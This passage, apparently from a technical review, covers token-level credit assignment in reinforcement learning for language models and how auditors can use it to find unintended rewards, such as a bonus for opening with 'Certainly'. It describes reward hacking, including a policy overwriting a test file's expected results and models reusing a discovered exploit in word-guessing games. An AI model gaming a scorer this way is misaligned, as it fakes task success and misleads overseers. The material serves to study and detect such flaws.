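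$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the critic's estimate of the value credit. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate values cancel and leave $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, which includes random variation from everything that came later. With a perfect critic, "Certainly" before a wrong answer gets a credit of $0.4-0.5\lambda$, so it is rewarded if $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and penalised if it is above.

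Language-model training usually sets $\lambda$ close to 1. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tried values from 0.95 to 1 for PPO and found that 1 worked best. When $\lambda = 1$, a poor critic makes training noisier but doesn't bias its average direction. A PPO run can therefore succeed even if the critic is useless at comparing neighbouring tokens, so a successful run is no reason to trust the critic's credit map.

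At lower $\lambda$ the critic's errors enter the credit directly. If the critic values the other opening at 0.7 instead of 0.5, its credit becomes +0.1 instead of −0.1. Most tokens change the expected reward very little, so even small errors can reverse the sign of their credit. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains models that write text in blocks, reports a clear drop in accuracy after adding a critic and suggests such reversals as the cause, though it did not measure them.

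Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic could rank steps. Using a 7-billion-parameter model in training on competition mathematics, they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and ran 256 continuations from each to find the best one. For most of the training run, the critic picked the best step about as often as chance would. Yet it was well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in value. A critic can probably score this high by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in one solution.

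The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble the training data, but not for later steps, which are more varied. If so, a critic's estimates are more likely to reveal a rewarded opening than an exploit deep inside a long response.

Later, *TPPO* (2026) also found that standard critics fail to track how the value changes along a response. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes this partly to requiring the critic to produce a single number in one pass, and has it write out its reasoning first. An ordinary reward model cannot directly replace a critic because, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), its scores for unfinished responses are largely incoherent until close to the end. Extra training can make those scores usable as values.

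### Restarting from a prefix

*VinePPO* replaces the critic with sampling. It estimates $V(s)$ at a chosen prefix by sampling $K$ new continuations from the policy and taking their average reward under the scorer. The credit is the difference between the estimates for neighbouring prefixes. It is correct on average for any $K$, and the default was $K=9$. To save computation, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated values only between reasoning steps, roughly one line or clause each, and gave all tokens in a step the same credit.

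A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time, even though each step took 380 seconds instead of 80. The 7-billion-parameter model did so in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. *VinePPO* also reached higher accuracy than GRPO when each method had the same number of training responses, not counting the extra continuations.

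Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In a problem about the vertex of a parabola, nearly all the credit went to the two lines that complete the square (+0.2 and +0.5). In another solution, the line where the model confused a function's input with its output got −0.6.

A third example is harder to interpret. The task was to write $\frac{4+3c}{7}+2$ as a single fraction. One correct line of routine algebra got −0.3, and the next got +0.4. The credits for the whole solution add up to +0.1, so the model was already solving this problem about 90 percent of the time. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that neither line was wrong or insightful. One low estimate of the expected reward after the first line would produce both the fall and the rise, so chance may account for part of them.

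### How many continuations it takes

With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate near 0.5, an estimate from $K$ continuations has a variance of $0.25/K$. The difference between two independent estimates therefore has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{K}}.$$

For $K=10$, this standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the credit of almost any single token. Resolving a credit of 0.05 at two standard errors takes 800 continuations from each prefix, which would total about 18 million for a response of 23,000 tokens.

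Finding one large incentive takes far fewer continuations. "Certainly" has a credit of 0.4, and with 14 continuations from each of the two prefixes, that would be two standard errors above zero. If the bonus were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the credit would be 0.04 and the auditor would need about 1,250 from each. An auditor who already suspects a word can also pool prompts. Ten continuations from each prefix at 80 prompts measure the word's average credit as precisely as 800 from each prefix measure its credit at one prompt.

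The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reduces the number of prefixes by using a binary search to find what it calls *pivotal tokens*. The search compares the success rates at the two ends of a stretch of text and divides the stretch only if they differ by more than a threshold. It finds every pivotal token if the success rate moves in nearly one direction, but it can miss a gain that a later loss cancels. With a threshold of 0.2, it would stop without dividing "Certainly" plus a wrong answer, because the credits of +0.4 and −0.5 add up to a change of only −0.1.

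Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, estimated the success rate after every token from 64 continuations. They flagged a token as a *cliff* if the success rate fell by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. The analysis covered seven models' solutions to 230 mathematics problems and took 4,047 GPU-hours, about two and a half per solution.

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed at school problems, restarting it just before the first cliff token gave a right answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when that token was kept. Both rates come from fresh continuations, so the gap isn't an artefact of selecting unusually low estimates.

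Many cliffs are nevertheless doubtful. At a success rate of 0.5, chance alone would flag roughly 3 in 1,000 tokens, and long solutions have thousands of tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 48 percent of the cliffs were tokens that the model had at least a 99 percent chance of writing. Such a token can't lower the success rate by more than 0.01, but the rule flags only drops of at least 0.18, so most of these cliffs must be estimation errors. Ko and colleagues also found that training on near-certain cliffs raised accuracy less than training on the others. They attribute this to the model's confidence, but sampling noise would explain it too.

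Even a real, sharp drop in the success rate may not occur at the mistake itself. In one solution to a competition problem, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the arithmetic error was at neither. The rate recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. As with large updates, an auditor who finds a token with high credit has to read what follows it to learn what earned the reward.

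### Is a restarted model in the same state?

All these methods feed the text of a prefix back into the model, on the assumption that this restores the state in which the model wrote the next token. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that it does so only approximately. Hardware rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which in turn depends on how the software groups its work. The resulting differences are tiny, but when the choice between two tokens is close, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the response.

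Matteson measured the effect using school mathematics problems, at tokens where the model's top two candidates were close in probability. The credit was the success rate after the chosen token minus the success rate after the best alternative. The first pass continued from the original run's saved internal state. The second repeated it exactly, to show how much the measurement varies by itself, and the third restarted from text. All three used the same random seeds.

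In the main experiment, with four continuations per token, the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) differed between the first pass and the restarted pass in 33.8 percent of cases. It differed between the first pass and the exact repeat in 15.1 percent. Most differences were between zero and a small positive or negative number. The sign switched between positive and negative in 3.9 percent of cases after restarting and 1.1 percent after the exact repeat.

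The errors averaged about zero, so restarting from text should not distort averages over many tokens. A list of "critical" tokens is less reliable. When Matteson selected the tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the list from restarted text had an overlap of 0.68 with the original list, where 1 means identical. The exact repeat had an overlap of only 0.84. With four continuations, the standard error can be as large as 0.35, so much of the disagreement may be sampling noise that the shared random seeds would otherwise have hidden.

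Matteson recommends software that always adds numbers in the same order, which eliminated the disagreement in a test. If that isn't possible, researchers should continue from the saved internal state instead of restarting from text. Either way, they should run the same measurement twice and report how often the two runs disagree. This check takes one extra batch and would be just as useful to an auditor. Zhang points out a larger problem for models that act through tools, because restoring the text doesn't restore the files or web pages that the model has changed.

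### Choosing where to restart

If only a few prefixes matter, a method can save most of the computation by restarting only from those. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to choose the restart point. The model writes its solution as a series of separate thoughts. When a solution fails, the same model reads it and names the first wrong thought. The method then samples four new continuations from just before that thought and compares their rewards with each other, as GRPO does. It trains only on the new text in these samples, and completes the batch with four ordinary responses sampled from the prompt. The method doesn't estimate values, but because the continuations share a prefix, differences in their rewards must come from what the policy wrote after it.

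On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with chosen restarts than with GRPO. Restarts at random thoughts did no better than GRPO, so the benefit depends on where the restarts occur. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, judged that about half of the chosen restarts came at or before the first error. From those, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent for restarts after the first error.

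The results on other tasks are less clear. When two models were trained on 400 olympiad problems, chosen restarts gave the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for one model and six of ten for the other. But the 14-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad problems fell from 26.0 percent before training to 25.5 percent after. Its largest gains were in subjects such as physics, where results varied widely between runs, so better credit for mathematical steps can't be the whole explanation.

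This way of choosing restarts is poorly suited to an audit because it looks for mistakes in failed responses, while successful exploits occur in responses with high scores. An auditor could instead take responses with unexpectedly high scores, ask a model which step looks least like honest work, and restart before that step.

### Showing the critic other responses

A trained critic takes little compute to run, so a more accurate one could avoid most of the sampling. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary critic has to infer from a prefix both what the scorer rewards and what the policy will do next. Their critic's input also contains other responses to the same prompt, each with its reward, which provide evidence of both.

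Manvi and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained a critic, based on the same model, to predict the reward at every token of a response from the other responses. The critic must not be given the response under evaluation or its reward. When they deliberately included both, the critic simply copied the reward, so its training loss fell to zero and its values no longer correlated with those of the critic trained without them.

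To measure accuracy, they compared predictions with the average of eight continuations at nine points in each of 16 responses:

| Position in response | Error of ordinary critic | Error with other responses shown |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper describes these as squared errors. On that scale, the ordinary critic did worse in the middle of a response than a constant guess of 0.5, whose squared error is at most 0.25. The better critic's 0.12 still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35, partly from noise in the eight continuations. Errors that neighbouring prefixes share cancel when their values are subtracted to compute credit, so the differences may be more accurate than the values, but the test didn't measure the differences directly.

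Training results suggest that the differences were useful. Each model trained with PPO on 1,024 new responses, with the critic fixed in advance. These are the accuracies on a 2025 mathematics competition, in percent:

| Critic | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| With other responses shown | 16.6 | 29.3 |

The untrained model scored 9.5 percent and GRPO reached 19.0 percent. At $\lambda=0.99$ the better critic made no difference, because the credit came mostly from the final reward. At $\lambda=0$, where each token's credit was the critic's estimate of its value credit, training with the ordinary critic barely improved on the untrained model, while training with the better critic gave the best result. The evidence so far comes from a single round of training one small model on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

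Venkatraman and colleagues also gave critics extra information, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle or the other responses in the group. Training improved on all four tasks, even though they kept $\lambda$ at 1, where the critic can only reduce noise. In a second method, they mixed the critic's value with the group average and gave the critic more weight the better it predicted rewards. Both methods are safe ways to train with an imperfect critic, but at $\lambda=1$ they don't test whether the critic's changes in value from token to token are right.

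A critic that takes scored responses as input could be good at finding unintended incentives. If responses that open with "Certainly" score higher than the rest, the input contains that pattern, and the critic's value estimate should rise at that word. Nobody has yet tested this with a deliberately flawed reward.

### Exploits that the policy doesn't finish

Value credit covers anything the scorer rewards, including exploits nobody has thought of, but only to the extent that the current policy carries them out. Suppose a policy passes a programming task's tests half the time by honest work, and could always pass by opening the test file and overwriting the expected results. If it sometimes opens the file but never overwrites anything, opening the file has a value credit of zero. If it overwrites the results one time in a hundred after opening the file, the credit is 0.005, and detecting that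 at two standard errors would take 80,000 continuations from each prefix. If it does so half the time, the credit is 0.25 and about 30 continuations from each prefix are enough.

An exploit can move quickly from the first situation to the last. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play series of ten word-guessing games in which they could find the hidden solution and kept a memory between games. Models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Part of this pattern may reflect differences between runs, since a model that cheated early may have been more inclined to cheat from the start. Still, a value estimate made before the discovery would have been a poor predictor of how often the model used the exploit afterward.

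The auditor can write the missing step instead of waiting for the policy to produce it. In the programming example, the command that overwrites the expected results has a credit of nearly +0.5 even if the policy would almost never produce it, because after that command the tests pass no matter what else the policy writes. This method finds the flaw only if the auditor thinks of the exploit or takes it from a stronger model's attempts.

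Even a large, precise value credit doesn't show whether the designers meant to reward the token. "Certainly" has a credit of +0.4 and a right answer has +0.5, but the designers meant to reward only the right answer. An auditor can separate the two by also using a trusted method, such as a careful human grader, to check the continuations for correctness. When credit is computed from these grades, the right answer keeps its +0.5 and "Certainly" drops to zero. Such grading may be far too expensive for training, but an audit needs it only at the few prefixes where the scorer's credit is large.

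## Credit from attribution inside the reward model

Estimating value credit requires many sampled continuations because the policy decides what follows each token. Score attribution leaves out the policy and divides a finished response's reward-model score among its tokens. In the running example, a reward model gives 1.5 to "Certainly" plus a right answer, and attribution should assign 0.5 of that to "Certainly". To find this share, an analyst can edit the text and score it again, or use quantities the network computes on the way to the score.

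### Attention weights

Most reward models are transformers, networks in which each position gathers information from other positions. *Attention weights* set how much it takes from each. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these weights to divide the score, a method called attention-based credit or ABC:

$$c_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y).$$

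Here $\alpha_t$ is the last layer's attention weight on token $t$ when the reward model computes the score. ABC averages this weight over the layer's attention heads and rescales it so that the weights on the response add up to 1. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

Attention weights can't be negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the total score. "Certainly" followed by a wrong answer scores 0.5, so the wrong answer gets positive credit. The sign of the total is also arbitrary, because a reward model learns from comparisons, which determine the differences between scores but not their zero point. Adding 5 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged but could turn all the credits in a response from negative to positive.

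A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the score either. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important words earlier in the sentence.

Chan and colleagues reported faster and more stable training than with a single score at the end. But *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on question answering, and suggests that attention weights don't fully capture what the reward model credits.

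### Changes in the score as the response grows

RED gives each token the amount by which it changes the reward model's score:

$$c_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{<t}).$$

The network already has a hidden state at every position, based only on the text up to that point. RED applies the final scoring layer to all of these states, so one pass gives every prefix a score. The credits add up to the score of the response minus the score of the prompt alone, and individual credits can be negative. Li and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the largest share of the credit.

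If the reward model adds 0.5 for "Certainly" and 1 for a right answer, RED recovers both numbers. But if the model adds the 0.5 only when the answer is also right, the score is still zero after "Certainly", so RED gives that word no credit and gives the right answer 1.5. RED credits whichever token completes a rewarded combination, so an auditor would miss the opening word's effect on the reward.

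RED also depends on scores for unfinished text, although reward models normally learn from complete responses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final scores for responses to 50 prompts. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. A low early correlation is partly unavoidable, since the final score also depends on text that the policy hasn't written yet. Ordinary reward models also give incoherent scores early in a response, which is a more serious problem for finding a rewarded opening.

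Training a reward model on prefixes can make its prefix scores more meaningful. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model to score partial and complete responses consistently. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) labels each prefix as preferred or rejected according to the full response it came from. With unlimited data, the resulting model's preference between two prefixes reflects how often each leads to a preferred response. Its scores then approximate value, averaged over the responses in the preference data. These scores are useful, but they don't explain how the original reward model scored a particular finished text.

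RED's training results are mixed. Li and colleagues found that it consistently improved on PPO with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a later experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RED won 13.2 percent of comparisons on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval, while GRPO won 37.4 percent.

### Replacing a token with a null token

A more direct approach is to blank out one token, score the response again and record the difference. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence this way. Let $e_i$ be the *embedding* of token $i$, the vector that represents it at the network's input, and let $E$ be the list of all embeddings in the response. Replacing $e_i$ with the embedding $e_\varnothing$ of a "null" token gives

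$$I_i = r(E) - r(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

This takes one pass through the reward model per token, or about 23,000 passes for a long mathematical solution. Their method, P2T, instead uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the score as a straight line between the two embeddings:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} r(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token at once.

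For the simple sum of 0.5 and 1, removal gives the right shares. The gradient approximation does too if the score is linear in the embeddings, but it can fail badly if the score levels off. Suppose the bonus is $0.5(2u-u^2)$, where $u$ runs from 0 at the null token to 1 at "Certainly". Replacing the word with the null token lowers the score by 0.5, but the slope at $u=1$ is zero, so the approximation gives the word no credit.

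The null token should carry no information, but every available choice does something to the text. P2T uses the padding token, which software normally adds to make texts equally long. Wu and colleagues tested four choices by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with the resulting credit:

| Null token | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
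| Vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| Marker that ends the model's turn | 50.3 |

The end marker did slightly worse than using no token-level credit, which gave 50.6 percent. The paper suggests that the marker makes the response look finished, and whether a response is complete affects its score. The problem with the average and the zero vector is instead that the reward model was not trained on them as inputs.

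Even padding carries some meaning. In the version published at a computer-vision conference, Wu and colleagues justify using padding by saying that it was designed to have no meaning. In the October 2026 revision, they acknowledge that the same token marks document boundaries in the training text of Qwen models, and argue only that it almost never occurs inside a solution.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies the gradient approach to a language model judge that writes its verdict as a token. The method takes the gradient of that token's log-probability and multiplies it by each response token's embedding. This is P2T's calculation with a vector of zeros as the null token. The method then converts the results into positive shares of the total, so it no longer distinguishes tokens that helped from those that hurt.

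### Shapley values

Blanking out one token at a time can count an interaction twice. If the bonus requires a right answer, blanking "Certainly" lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.0, and blanking the answer lowers it to zero. The two credits, 0.5 and 1.5, add up to 2.0, which is more than the score. The gradient gives the same result if the bonus is a product of the two parts.

Blanking can give too little credit to redundant parts of a response. Suppose the response contains "Certainly" twice and the reward model adds a bonus for it only once. Blanking either occurrence leaves the reward unchanged, so both get zero credit. A reward for a habit that recurs throughout a response, such as flattery, could therefore go undetected.

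Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, avoid both problems. Start with an empty response, add its $N$ parts in some order, and record how much the score changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score of a response that contains only the parts in $S$. If an empty response scores zero, the values add up to the total. Parts that contribute equally get equal credit, and a part that never changes the score gets none.

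When the bonus requires a right answer, "Certainly" adds nothing if it arrives first and 0.5 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. These are the credits that the three methods give to "Certainly" and the right answer:

| Method | Bonus always paid | Bonus only with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growing prefix (RED) | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0 and 1.5 |
| Blanking out | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
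| Shapley value | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.25 and 1.25 |

The answers in the last column are all valid. The extra 0.5 comes from the combination, and each method divides it by a different rule. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a particular set of fairness conditions, but an auditor who wants to know how much a policy would gain by adding "Certainly" to a right answer needs the 0.5 that blanking out gives.

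An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of the $N$ parts, which takes $2^N$ scores, or more than a million for 20 parts. For longer responses, Cao and colleagues reduce this number by treating phrases or sentences as the parts. They also group neighbouring parts and add or remove distant groups only as a whole, an approximation called the *Owen value*. The number of scores then grows with the square of $N$. They replace missing parts with blank spaces, so the reward model has to score text with gaps in it.

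In the film review, Cao and colleagues' method gave "powerful" a credit of +2.2 and "moving" +4.0, with negative credit in the unfavourable phrase. They tested it by training with PPO on three tasks. These are the final reward-model scores:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Score spread evenly | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
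| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly also helped on two tasks, so part of the gain there may come from giving rewards earlier. In comparisons by a separate language model, the Shapley-trained summaries beat those from ordinary training 61.2 percent of the time and those from ABC 60.3 percent of the time.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, estimate credit by scoring many versions of a response with different tokens masked, then fitting a linear model to the scores:

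$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and $\phi_i$ is its credit. They used two standard tools: SHAP, which weights the versions to approximate Shapley values, and LIME, which gives more weight to versions close to the original. On one dataset, both had win rates of about 54 percent against the starting model, compared with 48.7 percent for ordinary training and 51.4 percent for ABC. On another, SHAP's win rate was 53.8 percent, below ordinary training at 57.6 percent and ABC at 61.4 percent.

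Koo and colleagues treat the token scores as noisy and search for the best way to mix them with the original reward. Mixing SHAP and LIME raised the win rate on the second dataset to 64.8 percent. The search judged each mixture by the reward the trained policy earned, so it favored scores that were useful for training, whether or not they explained the reward accurately.

### Combining the reward gradient with the policy's update

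All the methods so far describe the text alone. Training, however, changes a token's probability at the expense of its alternatives, and the effect depends on how likely the policy considers each one. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, include these probabilities. Their method, DATC, estimates how much each possible token $b$ at position $t$ would raise the score compared with the policy's average choice:

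$$C_t(b) = \Big\langle f_t,\; W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\,W_c \Big\rangle,$$

where $f_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position, $W_b$ is the reward model's embedding of token $b$, and $p_t(c)$ is the policy's probability for token $c$. If the score is linear, $C$ is +0.4 for "Certainly", −0.1 for another opening and +0.5 for a right answer. These are exactly the value credits, from one backward pass instead of sampled continuations.

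They match because the opening doesn't affect the answer in this example. If a careful opening made the policy more likely to answer correctly, its value credit would include that benefit, but $C$ would not, because DATC holds the rest of the response fixed.

DATC then asks whether making the sampled token $a_t$ more likely would raise the score. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the answer is

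$$d_t = \sum_b p_t(b)\,C_t(b)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b=a_t]-p_t(b)\big).$$

This gives +0.128 for "Certainly", +0.25 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. GRPO's advantage $A$ for the response still decides whether its tokens become more or less likely, and DATC changes only their weights:

$$\tilde A_t = A\cdot T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau).$$

The softmax turns the numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how uneven they are. In the main experiments, no token could get more than four times its usual weight.

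A response with "Certainly" followed by a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.1. DATC puts more of this penalty on the wrong answer and less on "Certainly", which is correct given the flawed reward model. Training would therefore penalise the rewarded word less for later mistakes, and the policy would probably learn the unintended habit faster.

Hu and colleagues tested DATC on general instructions with models from two families. It had higher average results than GRPO on all four measures in all four settings, with 5.7 to 9.1 percent more GPU time. These results are for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, starting from its base version after light fine-tuning:

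| Training method | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 |
| DATC with weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6 |

The shuffled version is the most informative control because it has the same uneven weights but puts them on the wrong tokens. The gain disappears, so it depends on which tokens DATC credits. With the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the advantage over GRPO on AlpacaEval was 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs.

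In one example from Hu and colleagues, a response begins "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece". The word "accurately" got a very high weight, which they interpret as credit for more precise terminology. But the weight would fit equally well if the reward model favoured words that sound precise, whether or not the correction is right. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by scoring the same phrase with a false correction.

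DATC needs a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy. P2T and Shapley values don't have this restriction, though an analyst may have to match the reward model's tokens to the policy's.

### Influence on the model's own answer

A program that checks answers has no gradient, so these gradient methods can't be applied to it. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replace the question "what affects the reward?" with "what affects the model's own final answer?" They mask a token in the reasoning and measure how far the probabilities of the final answer move:

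$$I_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{answer}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{answer}}^{(t\ \text{masked})}\big).$$

The method gives more of the response's advantage to tokens with high influence than to others. Masking makes training take 4.2 times as long per token, even when the software processes the masked versions in parallel. A faster version, which takes 1.4 times as long as GRPO, adds a little random noise to all embeddings and uses one backward pass to estimate which token's noise affected the answer most.

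Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 51.3 percent with GRPO, 53.7 with masking and 53.2 with the gradient version. It averaged 51.1 percent with random token weights.

This is also one of the few methods whose credit map researchers have compared with something other than training results. Li and colleagues took 500 solutions, replaced one token at a time with the policy's second choice, and let the policy finish the solution from there. A token counted as causal if the replacement changed whether the answer was right. Both versions of the method identified these tokens more reliably than entropy did, and the masking version did better. The test is somewhat noisy, because a single new continuation can succeed or fail by luck.

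When a verifier reads only the final answer and the rest of the reasoning stays fixed, masking a token can change the probability of an accepted answer by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, where $I_t$ is the token's influence score. Masking a token with a score of 0.02 can therefore change that probability by at most 0.1.

The guarantee doesn't hold for a verifier whose score also depends on the rest of the response. "Certainly" doesn't affect the answer, so its influence is zero no matter how large a bonus a faulty verifier gives it. A high influence also doesn't show whether the token helped or hurt, because the KL divergence is never negative.

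### Better training doesn't prove that the map is right

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by whether they improve training. That is a reasonable test for a training method but a weak one for an explanation. P2T provides a clear example. Its scores have a sign, which shows whether a token raised or lowered the reward, and an auditor would certainly want to know that. But P2T discards the sign and gives each token a reward of

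$$R_s\Big(1+\eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\Big),$$

where $R_s$ is the score of the reasoning step that contains the token, and $\eta$ is normally 0.5. In a highly rated step, a token that pulled the score *down* can therefore get extra reward. Keeping the sign lowered average accuracy from 53.8 to 52.6 percent. The less informative map trained the better model.

Much of P2T's gain also came from a simpler source, the reward model's scores for whole steps. Adding these scores to GRPO raised the result from 48.0 to 50.6 percent, and dividing the credit within each step added the other 3.2 points. The choice of reward model mattered about as much, with results from 50.0 to 53.8 percent for the three that Wu and colleagues tried.

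The conference version describes a different formula, a softmax of the signed scores. Both versions report identical accuracies for this model on the five benchmarks they share, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how training used the attribution map. With the gradient version, a balanced mixture of raising and lowering weights reached 78.1 percent on one benchmark, compared with 75.8 percent for GRPO. Only raising the weights of influential tokens, which were found by the same method, made training unstable and resulted in 61.3 percent accuracy.

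Proving that a method leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't show that it credits the right tokens either, because any division that preserves each response's total reward, even a random one, has this property. Chan and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Koo and colleagues all give such proofs by treating their credits as potential-based shaping.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether token-level credit makes sense for preferences. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, which usually spans a sentence, and their judgements are noisy. Dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens can amplify that noise. In their experiments, training under aggressive settings was less stable with token-level credit alone than with sentence-level credit.

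One method replaces each sentence with several alternatives and measures how the reward model's score changes. It then divides each sentence's credit among its tokens within fixed limits. In comparisons judged by a language model, responses from training with this method won about 48 percent of the time, and responses from Shapley-based training won 43 percent. For an audit, the replacement step may be more useful than the training result, because the reward model is still scoring ordinary text after a sentence is replaced.

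### Reading a reward model before training

Score attribution needs only a reward model and some text, so an auditor can use it before policy training begins. It also works well for rare features. Training at first reinforces a rare word only weakly, but blanking out "Certainly" lowers the score by 0.5 no matter how rarely the policy uses it. If the word opened 1 percent of responses, the auditor would find about 100 examples in 10,000 samples, enough to check whether it consistently earns credit across unrelated prompts.

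For this purpose, the auditor should use the raw, signed scores rather than the training weights derived from them. When the probability of "Certainly" drops to 1 percent, DATC's final credit for the word falls from 0.128 to about 0.01, because a training step would hardly change that probability. By contrast, the intermediate quantity $C$ rises to nearly 0.5. $C$ also covers every token in the vocabulary, including those the policy never wrote. An auditor could list the openings with the highest estimates, insert each one into real responses and score the results. This would check the linear approximation and could reveal a favoured word that nobody had suspected.

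Blanking out tokens instead always risks making the text unnatural. Suppose a missing opening lowers the reward by 0.2 only because the sentence looks broken. "Certainly" then gets a credit of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and a harmless opening gets 0.2 instead of zero. Comparing words in the same position helps, since the difference between them is still 0.5. But this drop may not be the same for every word, especially if one is essential to the grammar.

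Blanking out tokens works even less well with unit tests. An auditor could delete parts of a program and rerun the tests, since the method needs no gradient. But if a working program has 100 tokens and fails if any one is removed, each token gets credit for the entire reward. The attribution map would look the same for a genuine solution and for code that exploits flaws in the tests. Cao and colleagues mention a related limit of Shapley values, which assume that the scorer can meaningfully evaluate partial text.

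A token map also doesn't show which concept produced a score. High credit for "accurately" could come from a preference for that word, for precise language or for corrections. Distinguishing these requires further edits or inspecting the network's internal features, for example with sparse autoencoders. One could test the whole approach directly by training a reward model with a known bonus for an irrelevant word, then checking whether attribution ranks that word above the thousands of harmless ones.

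## Comparing rewards with and without a given word

The simplest way to look for a hidden bonus is to collect many responses to the same prompts and compare the average reward of those that contain a certain word with the average reward of those that don't. This requires only the text and the scores, so it works without access to the inside of a reward model, and also when the reward comes from a program that has no gradient, such as a unit test.

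In the running example, the difference between the two averages equals the bonus of 0.5, because the opening doesn't affect the answer. If the policy were instead right 70 percent of the time after "Certainly" and 45 percent after other openings, the difference would be 0.75, and it would still be 0.25 without the bonus.

To separate the word from what accompanies it, the auditor can delete "Certainly" from a response and score the rest again. Let $w$ mean that a response contains the word, and let $R^-$ be its reward after the deletion. Then

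$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid w]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{no }w] = \mathbb{E}[R-R^-\mid w] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R^-\mid w]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{no }w]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the reward for the word itself, here 0.5. The bracket is how much better the rest of those responses is, here 0.25.

The covariance that drives the first GRPO updates is $p(1-p)$ times the difference on the left, so training would reinforce this opening even if the scorer gave the opening itself no credit. Only the edit comparison shows whether the scorer has a flaw.

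### A word that accompanies quality

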